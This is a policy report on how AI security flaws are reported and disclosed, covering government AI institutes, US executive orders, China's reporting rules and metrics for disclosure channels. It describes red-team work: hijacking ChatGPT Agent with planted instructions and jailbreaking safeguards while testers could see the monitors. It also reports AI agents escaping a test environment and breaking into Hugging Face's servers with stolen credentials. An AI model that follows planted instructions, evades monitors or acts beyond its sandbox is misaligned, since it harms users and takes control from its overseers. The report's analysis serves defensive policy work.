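On December 1, the heads of the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), and the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, faced questions about their own security in the House Financial Services Committee. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, summarized their answers:

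- Jonathan Gould of the OCC said the agency was looking critically at its public-facing portals and had hired a new information security chief and a new technology chief. It also uses Treasury's cybersecurity resources.
- Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said it worked closely with banks and other agencies to keep up with new threats.
- John Crews of the NCUA said its cyber audits had "gone well" and that its 2027 budget proposal included substantially more for cybersecurity.
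- Travis Hill of the FDIC said it was "very focused" on protecting its systems.

Crews was the only one of the four to cite audits, and a bank would need to see the results to judge how reassuring they are. Gould's answer is only partly reassuring. Treasury can afford better security than a small agency, but relying on the department, which had just reported an intrusion, could expose the OCC to its weaknesses. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the administration's regulators were taking the threat seriously and said that things would change in January.

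## Findings by government AI safety and security institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government institutes that test AI models. Such institutes usually have to ask developers for access, whereas a bank supervisor can demand records from a bank. Their testers can see parts of a system that outsiders can't, and in one case a developer fixed what they found within a day. Customers and other developers learn of such flaws only if someone publishes them. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models.

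(By late 2026 the US center's name had changed again. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) calls it "CAISSI".)

### From agreement to fix

Suppose the supplier of the office assistant lets CAISI test a new version before release. A finding would move roughly like this:

1. The supplier signs an agreement with CAISI. Signing is voluntary, and so is fixing whatever the testers find.
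2. The supplier gives the testers the assistant, perhaps with design documents and a version of the model that has no safeguards.
3. The testers plant instructions in a document and get the assistant to send files to an outside address.
4. They report the attack to the supplier privately.
5. The supplier changes the assistant, and the testers try to get around the change.
6. CAISI or the supplier publishes an account of the work, or neither does.

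CAISI's agreements are with the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help testers find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since they would learn little from a refusal.

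Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Several parts of the government may therefore know about a flaw while the model's customers don't.

### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work on September 12, 2025. The clearest case is in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which describes two new security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. This OpenAI product could operate a computer and use websites for its user. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into.

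CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent with planted instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. At that rate, an attacker targeting five users would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. CAISI immediately reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

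The attack needed both a software flaw and a behavioral flaw, so a team that specialized in only one of these could easily have missed it. A software security team might have closed the report on the two ordinary flaws as unexploitable, and a team that studied only the model might have seen the hijacking as a known weakness with limited consequences.

The ordinary software flaws probably also explain why the repair was so fast. A programmer can often correct a coding error in a day, and removing one necessary part of the attack stops all of it. OpenAI didn't say whether it had also made the agent harder to hijack.

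From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI strengthened the protections after each round, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, which screen text for dangerous content.

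UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers therefore found some failures that a real attacker would have much more trouble finding. By the end of testing, they needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and they set off many warnings while developing those techniques. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would probably catch a malicious user doing the same. That is plausible for a person working from one account, but less so for someone who spreads the attempts over hundreds of accounts or gets a finished jailbreak from someone else.

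Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defense against jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses the testers found before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

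| | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | CAISI | UK AISI | Both |
| Flaws reported | 2 | More than 12 reports | "A range", with no count |
| Success rate | About 50% for the combined attack | Not published | Not published |
| Time to fix | One business day | Not published | Not published |
| Retest | Not described | Repeated rounds | Repeated rounds |

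All of these figures come from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the work took place, but both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The institutes would presumably have objected if the companies had seriously misreported their findings. But a company that chooses which findings to describe has little reason to include one it couldn't fix, so the one-day repair may not be typical.

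In May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. It didn't say how many flaws the testers had found or how many the developers had fixed. The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to the number of flaws, because an evaluation can measure a model's capabilities without looking for flaws.

### What the agreements say about publication

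NIST's May announcement and UK AISI's 2025 statement contain no publication deadline comparable to CERT/CC's 45-day one. They also do not specify whether a developer can block publication, or whether an institute that finds a jailbreak in one company's model may warn other developers.

In the US, NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but its announcement doesn't explain what the new terms are. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding.

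The institutes have changed how they publish their findings. In December 2024 the US and UK institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model and a technical report, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In September 2025 they left the companies to publish the details.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI's private testing was supposed to continue.

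The pause continued past the summer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had staff reporting to the White House.

CAISI has continued to contribute to public work on testing methods. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, NIST asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A hospital can use such documents to learn how to test an AI model, but not to find out whether the model it uses has failed a test.

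### Public evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has treated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, differently from its American partners. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so CAISI can test them without an agreement. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025, and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. CAISI doesn't seem to have given DeepSeek time to fix the flaws before publishing.

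The pause in June threatened this work too. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wrote that CAISI had found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, and that publishing these findings helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

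Immediate publication makes more sense for an open-weight model than for ChatGPT Agent. DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the people who run the model are best able to reduce the danger. Unlike a private report to DeepSeek, the published evaluation can prompt a bank to choose another model or keep this one away from customers' files.

Still, DeepSeek also runs a hosted service that it can change, and it could use a private report to improve its next model. DeepSeek replied before publication in CERT/CC's 2025 case on shared jailbreaks, so advance notice is feasible. An evaluator can also withhold the exact prompts, as Maple and colleagues did.

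The different treatment also distorts comparisons. If CAISI publishes flaws in Chinese models and reports flaws in American models privately, a buyer will see a long list for one group and almost nothing for the other, whatever their actual security. CAISI could solve this by testing both groups the same way and publishing both sets of results. To be fair, it would give every developer the same short notice, then publish the success rates and keep the dangerous details private. American developers might not agree to this, and unlike DeepSeek, most of them can refuse to hand over their models.

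### Pre-release access under Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order that created Gold Eagle (Section 2(d)) created another route for the government to test models early. Section 3 gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access.

The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and defense officials. The three lead agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, on how to design the process, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

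According to the order's text in the Federal Register, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". This period ends before the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on March 31 and to everyone else in May, the government could have it from March 1. Developers can also work with the government to choose the partners. Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing.

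The White House finalized its AI model evaluation framework in August, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would see it. In November, the National Cyber Director's office refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

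According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, models stay in high-security environments where access is restricted and logged in detail. Officials from several offices take part and have encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

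The NSA's benchmark measures how capable a model is at cyber tasks, and a highly capable model may have excellent safeguards. The review under the order is not primarily a search for flaws, and if a reviewer happened to find a jailbreak, the order doesn't require anyone to tell the developer. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Budd's letter interprets this as leaving the choice to the NSA director, but the order explicitly gives the director only the decision about which models are covered.

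A 30-day review period would have been long enough to address the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI and OpenAI spent more than three months on biological safeguards, so the period would be too short for similar work. A developer that submits a nearly finished model also has little time to retrain it.

CAISI's separate agreements are therefore still useful. CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for chemical and biological risks as well as cyber capabilities, and it looks for flaws in finished products. The two programs overlap most in cyber testing. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The NSA knows more about foreign hackers, but CAISI has more experience working with developers on fixes, so it would probably be best for the NSA to pass flaws to CAISI. It isn't publicly known whether this happens.

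The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as the institute that houses CERT/CC. These centers depend on the government for money rather than on AI companies, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Adding an assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

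A simpler improvement would be for the government to tell developers in advance whether it will want to review their model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold for review, based on computing power or capability. An attacker would gain little from knowing this threshold.

### Reports from outside researchers

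It is unclear whether either institute has a formal process for findings from outside researchers. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, which suggests that it serves companies. The institutes' accounts of their work with OpenAI and Anthropic concern flaws that their own staff found. They don't cover how the institutes would handle a jailbreak reported by an outside researcher.

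A researcher can write to an institute, but may not get a case number, a reply or a publication date. CERT/CC offers a tracked case and has a publication policy, so it is the safer choice for a researcher who wants to tell only one organization besides the developer. Telling an institute as well could be useful if a jailbreak gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon, because the institute's testers have relevant expertise and may have access to several companies' models.

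Before sending dangerous details to an institute, a researcher should ask whether it will tell every affected developer and whether the researcher may publish later. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may not protect an email sent to CAISI.

### Does voluntary access keep institutes quiet?

A developer that dislikes an institute's report can refuse to provide its next model. An institute that depends on early access therefore has a reason to soften its findings or leave them unpublished, even if no developer threatens this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains more broadly that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they chose. "Entirely" is too strong because governments also run tests, but developers do decide what most government testers see before release.

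The usual defense of private cooperation between institutes and developers is that it gets more flaws fixed. Without OpenAI's help, CAISI would have found ChatGPT Agent harder to understand, and UK AISI couldn't have tested the safeguards one by one. A developer also can't silence an institute completely, because the institute can buy access to a released product like anyone else and publish what it finds. Institutes have published results about a partner's model, as in the o1 report.

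This reply is convincing about fixes but less convincing about publication. An institute would better demonstrate its independence by publishing a serious, unfixed flaw over a partner's objections, and neither the o1 report nor the 2025 posts are clearly an example of this. An agreement could reduce the problem by setting a publication date before testing starts, when neither side knows what the testers will find.

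In the US, however, the administration ordered the 2026 pause in publication a week after OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI, so developers don't seem to have been the cause. Legal powers to demand access would free an institute from depending on developers, but its own government could still stop it from publishing.

Developers may also have less choice about granting access than it seems. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable offline. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after this no developer can safely refuse to take part. The think tank is a consistent critic of the administration, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. But if the argument is right,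 an institute no longer needs to worry much about losing access, and the White House is the main obstacle to publishing its findings.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Testing also depends on employees who can explain the developer's systems to outsiders. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that this job can be risky, or at least that employees may believe it is. The outsider was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, not a government institute.

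In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

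The two sides disagree about the reasons:

- Korbak said that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason, but only verbally and without details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
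- Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
- OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It didn't link them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

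OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell whether contact with METR caused any of the dismissals. A company may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees, but it could still publish its general rules for what staff may tell an evaluator. That would help the people who now have to do Korbak's job.

The three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. METR finished its report on Hugging Face, so the dispute isn't evidence that OpenAI blocked that investigation, but it may harm later ones. An engineer who has seen a colleague fired might answer only the questions an evaluator asks, and not mention a weakness the evaluator failed to ask about.

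Government testers also rely on frequent, direct contact with AI companies. Anthropic described daily communication with the institutes during critical phases of testing, and OpenAI described frequent informal meetings between technical teams. Having lawyers review every sentence would badly slow these conversations. An agreement could instead list the kinds of information that named employees may share, and require the company to put any complaint about their disclosures in writing.

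## Passing findings across borders

CAISI and OpenAI could deal with the ChatGPT Agent flaws directly because both are American. A flaw in the open-source model server from the earlier examples is harder to handle, since the server's maintainers may live in several countries and companies run it in many more. Each national agency that hears of the flaw can warn its own country's companies, but it might also pass the details to its country's intelligence services. The United Nations' 2015 norms for state behavior online encourage countries to share information about vulnerabilities and remedies. The norms are voluntary, so who learns what depends mostly on national laws and alliances.

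### EU CSIRTs and the Five Eyes agencies

The NIS2 Directive puts the member states' CSIRTs into one network, along with the team that protects the EU's own institutions. They exchange information about vulnerabilities, near misses and incidents, and a team whose country may be affected by an incident can ask the others to discuss it. NIS2 doesn't require a country to hand over information if doing so would harm its essential security interests. A team may also share with counterparts outside the EU, usually under a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label.

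The network could be especially useful for behavioral flaws because a model's safeguards often work better in some languages than in others. If the Irish team learns that planted English instructions make an office assistant leak files, the Polish team can try the same instructions in Polish, since the supplier's fix may have blocked only the English version.

The Five Eyes are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their cybersecurity agencies often publish joint warnings, as they did about Log4j in December 2021, and have also published joint advice on AI. NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) carries the names of agencies from 18 countries, including France, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, and acknowledges contributions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It gives public advice on building AI systems but doesn't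 set up a way to exchange information about flaws. The agencies don't seem to have published rules for sharing unpatched flaws with each other.

In four of the five countries, the cybersecurity agency is part of the electronic spying agency, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. In the US, CISA is separate from the NSA, but the two work closely together. Combining the agencies gives defenders access to what spies know about foreign hackers. It also means that a finder who reports a flaw to the British center is reporting it to part of an agency that breaks into computers.

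### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes have their own network, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China isn't a member. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

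The network appears to share test methods, not findings. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, how to get a model to show its full abilities, and what to log. Shared methods can still help institutes compare results on flaws. If the British institute measures a jailbreak's success rate at 28% and the Japanese institute measures it at 12%, they can tell whether the model has changed only if they used the same settings and scoring rules.

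In a related post, Canada's institute argued for being open about methods but withholding jailbreak details and dangerous datasets. That is sensible for publication, but it leaves open whether one institute may send such details privately to another. This probably depends on each institute's agreements with developers, which are mostly secret.

### China's 48-hour rule

In China, a supplier must tell the government about a vulnerability within two days, even if nobody has exploited it, whereas the EU's 24-hour rule applies only after an attack. The report goes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which the industry ministry opened on September 1, 2021, the day China's rule took effect. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. NVDB immediately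 forwards the report to a national center for security notifications and to the country's internet emergency response team.

Article 9 of the rule generally bars people from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, unless they have assessed the need to do so with the supplier and reported to the authorities. It also bars them from giving undisclosed details to foreign organizations or individuals, except the product's supplier.

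The exception for suppliers matters a great deal. A researcher in Beijing who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software may tell Microsoft, but apparently not CERT/CC. That makes flaws in several companies' products much harder to handle. If the finding is a jailbreak that works on eight models, the researcher could write to all eight developers but couldn't ask a foreign coordinator to do it. (It is also uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the rule, which covers flaws in "network products".)

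The best-known dispute under the rule involved a flaw in Log4j. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly, not because it had told a foreign organization.

Chinese findings continue to reach foreign suppliers. 爱范儿's *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026) reported that Microsoft had publicly thanked "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai", a Chinese researcher working with a Chinese model. The security company 360 found 13 flaws in Flowise, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The project's maintainers confirmed 12 and had fixed five by June, according to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), a company announcement. The flaws 360 found in Flowise and OpenClaw, another AI tool, included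 prompt injection as well as ordinary coding errors.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM, holds a larger collection of unpublished flaws. Its disclosure ledger (披露账本) listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 of the flaws were public. These include flaws in Linux and Apple's Safari browser. Flaws are normally kept secret until they are fixed, and Anthropic also has many unpatched findings. But Z.ai is a Chinese company and must answer to Chinese authorities, which may want to see the 2,383 unpublished flaws.

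Many Chinese researchers report flaws through private platforms, and the ministry is building closer ties with these platforms. On November 10, 2026, NVDB and platforms including Butian signed a code of conduct for collecting, assessing and publishing flaws, according to 钛媒体's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

### China's database of AI flaws

China also has a National AI Security Vulnerability Database (AIVD), which opened in April 2026 under CNNVD, a national vulnerability database separate from the industry ministry's NVDB. CNNVD had already reported on April 2 that AI-related flaws surged over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026), which also mentions continuing concern in Beijing about OpenClaw.

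Security companies do much of AIVD's technical work. 启明星辰 (2026), known in English as Venustech, says it submits flaws, checks and analyzes them, and helps with emergencies. The organizers named it among the first official support companies at a September conference in Chongqing (华龙网, *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞 院士专家来渝论道*, 2026).

A specialist database could give jailbreaks and poisoned models their own entries, solving a problem that the European Vulnerability Database has. It is unclear whether AIVD does this. Neither announcement describes a typical entry, gives the number of entries or explains how a foreign developer would learn of a flaw in its model.

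### One flaw, three maintainers

Suppose a company in Berlin, a company in Shanghai and a volunteer in California maintain the model server together. Both companies sell products that contain it. On March 1, 2027, a Canadian researcher tells all three and CERT/CC that a malformed request lets a stranger run commands on the server. They agree to a 45-day embargo.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who learns of the flaw |
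|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1 | The researcher reports it | The maintainers and CERT/CC |
| Wednesday, March 3 | The Shanghai company's two days end | NVDB and the two bodies it informs |
| Wednesday, March 10 | The Berlin company confirms an attack on a customer | The customer, if it didn't know already |
| Thursday, March 11 | The EU early warning is due | Germany's CSIRT, ENISA and normally other EU CSIRTs |
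| Saturday, March 13 | The fuller EU notification is due | The same agencies, with more detail |
| Thursday, April 15 | The embargo ends | Everyone |

The Chinese government learns of the flaw in the first week because the law requires a report. The volunteer in California has no general duty to tell the US government, so CISA may hear of the flaw later, and only if CERT/CC or one of the maintainers reports it. An embargo can't prevent compulsory reports. At most, the maintainers can agree beforehand to tell each other when they file one and, where the law allows, to leave the working attack out of it.

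Article 9 causes a further problem on CERT/CC's VINCE platform. The engineer in Shanghai can presumably talk to the other two maintainers, because the maintainers together are the server's supplier. But if the engineer finds a second way to trigger the bug, posting it in a VINCE case would also reveal it to CERT/CC and any foreign companies that use the server, none of which is the supplier. The engineer would have to send it to a colleague in Berlin or California and hope they passed it on, and a cautious company lawyer might forbid even that.

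Publication could also cause problems. If there is still no fix on April 15, CERT/CC may publish a warning while the Shanghai company may have to stay silent, in which case the company's customers would learn of the danger from an American website.

The other maintainers could avoid the two-day deadline by not telling the Shanghai maintainer until the patch was nearly ready. Microsoft did something similar in 2025. After Chinese hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software around the time the patches came out, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code in advance to security companies in countries that require reports to the government. That works for a company choosing its own partners, but it would harm an open-source project, where the person left out may have written the faulty code and be best able to fix it. A better plan for a flaw this serious would be to tell all three and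 aim for a patch within days. By March 3 too many people would know about the flaw for a 45-day embargo to be realistic, and by March 10 attackers would be using it anyway.

### Do governments use reported flaws for spying?

The suspicion about China rests partly on where reports go. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the ministry's reports to the national emergency response team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. CNNVD, which runs the new AI database, is also part of the Ministry of State Security. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that CNNVD usually published flaws quickly but was much slower with some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The company later found that CNNVD had changed the publication dates of many late entries.

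Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of unpatched flaws. This is weaker evidence, since Chinese researchers were already among the best in the world and the hackers could have found more flaws themselves. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a particular attack to a mandatory supplier report, and such a link would be very hard to prove from outside. A government could also use the reports for their official purpose of warning Chinese companies. The evidence shows that spies have access to some reports and have probably delayed publication of some flaws, but not how often they use what suppliers send.

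Western governments also keep flaws secret. For years, the NSA exploited a Windows flaw with an attack tool called EternalBlue. It told Microsoft about the flaw in early 2017, after someone had stolen the tool. The thieves published the tool that April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. No researcher had reported this flaw to the NSA, so the case isn't evidence that agencies misuse such reports. But it does show that even a well-protected agency can have a secret flaw stolen and used in attacks.

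### How governments decide what to keep

The US decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter dates from 2017. An agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, say whether the flaw matters to them and argue for telling the supplier or keeping it secret. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, its value for intelligence, and the damage to companies and allies if the secret came out. A board settles disagreements. The charter says disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

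Outsiders can't easily check this. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had decided to keep in earlier years. It didn't say how many it still kept, so 39 could be nearly all of the flaws or a small share. The process is also a policy that a president can change without Congress.

Reports from outside researchers have some protection. In a 2020 directive on flaws in federal agencies' own systems, CISA promised not to submit flaws it received under the directive to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. That promise doesn't clearly extend to a flaw in a commercial AI product.

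The process may miss behavioral flaws altogether because its charter excludes certain cases, such as the misuse of a device's available features. An AI office assistant that follows planted instructions is using its normal ability to read documents and send files, so an intelligence agency could argue that it needn't submit the attack for review. The exemption wouldn't cover a coding error in the model server.

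AI has also weakened the case for keeping flaws secret, which depends on the hope that nobody else will find the same flaw soon. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of a set of secret flaws within a year. The PHP flaws and the cryptographic weaknesses suggest that the rate is now much higher, at least for software that many people scan with similar models. Agencies should therefore review their past decisions about secrecy more often.

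The UK has published a similar process, but it exempts flaws that a partner has already reviewed and then shared. If the US decided to keep a flaw in a British-made AI product secret and shared it with GCHQ, the UK might never conduct its own review. China doesn't seem to have published a comparable process.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to create one. The White House announced a "channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for the administration's term "super intelligence", and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's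 one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a power company in Shanghai, Chinese officials might have suspected an attack by the US government. A quick message from the US could identify the model and explain how to block it. The Chinese side would still have to believe the message, and the US would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a powerful model. Either government may hesitate to send an alert that requires such an admission.

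Bessent said on November 10 that the channel was for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could help with CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, because DeepSeek could dispute the results more usefully if the two governments had agreed on the test methods.

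The leaders met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

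The incident channel also seems to lack basic rules. Just before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. As of early December, neither government appears to have answered these questions or confirmed that the channel is working. Trump and Xi could discuss it again at the G20 summit in Miami later this month.

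Even a working channel for incidents might not cover vulnerabilities. If an American tester finds a jailbreak that gets a Chinese model to help with a biological weapon, the tester can write to the developer, but the two governments have not announced any agreement to pass on such warnings.

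## Measuring whether a channel works

The US and Chinese governments have published nothing that shows whether their incident channel works, and many older channels publish little more than announcements. A finder choosing where to report a vulnerability, or a legislator deciding whether to fund a channel, needs figures that outsiders can compare across channels. Seven measures would be enough for most purposes.

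### Seven measures

| Measure | What to count | Who publishes something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Days until a person answers, ignoring automatic replies | Apparently no government channel |
| Share of duplicates | Reports of a flaw already in the queue, out of all reports | PHP's security team, but only combined with other closed reports |
| Share fixed | Fixed flaws out of all confirmed flaws from the same period | Anthropic gives totals for bugs its models find |
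| Time to fix | Days from report to fix, including flaws still open | OpenAI and PHP's team, for individual flaws |
| Warnings sent | Warnings, and how many recipients could act on them | Anyone can count CISA's alerts and CERT/CC's notes |
| Leaks | Details that escaped before the agreed date, and how early | The PHP Foundation, for its October leak |
| Kinds of flaw refused | Excluded types, and how many reports the channel rejected for that reason | CISA's AI playbook and PHP's policy list types, not numbers |

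Time to fix is easy to distort because the average can leave out flaws that are still open. If a channel confirms ten flaws and suppliers fix four of them in ten days each, the channel can truthfully report an average fix time of ten days, even if the other six are still open a year later.

A channel can also raise its share of fixed flaws by refusing difficult ones. A channel that accepts only coding errors will probably have a better record than one that also accepts jailbreaks, but it won't help someone who needs to report a jailbreak. For behavioral flaws, a channel should report the attack's success rate before and after the attempted fix, measured under the same conditions, instead of labeling the flaw "fixed".

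PHP's security team is more open than most government channels. Daubois (2026) wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between July 1 and October 14 the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. That is about eight decisions a week. Daubois admitted to a backlog but didn't give its size, and the 106 closed reports aren't broken down by reason, so outsiders can't calculate the share of duplicates. Still, Gold Eagle and ENISA's Single Reporting Platform don't seem to have published this much.

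### An illustrative backlog

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a week (the numbers here are invented). If 60% are duplicates, 400 distinct reports remain, and the analysts can validate 250 a week. The backlog grows by 150 a week and reaches 1,500 after ten weeks. A new report then waits six weeks (1,500 ÷ 250) before anyone validates it.

CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days. If those 45 days started when the report arrived, then after six weeks the supplier would have three days left to write a patch.

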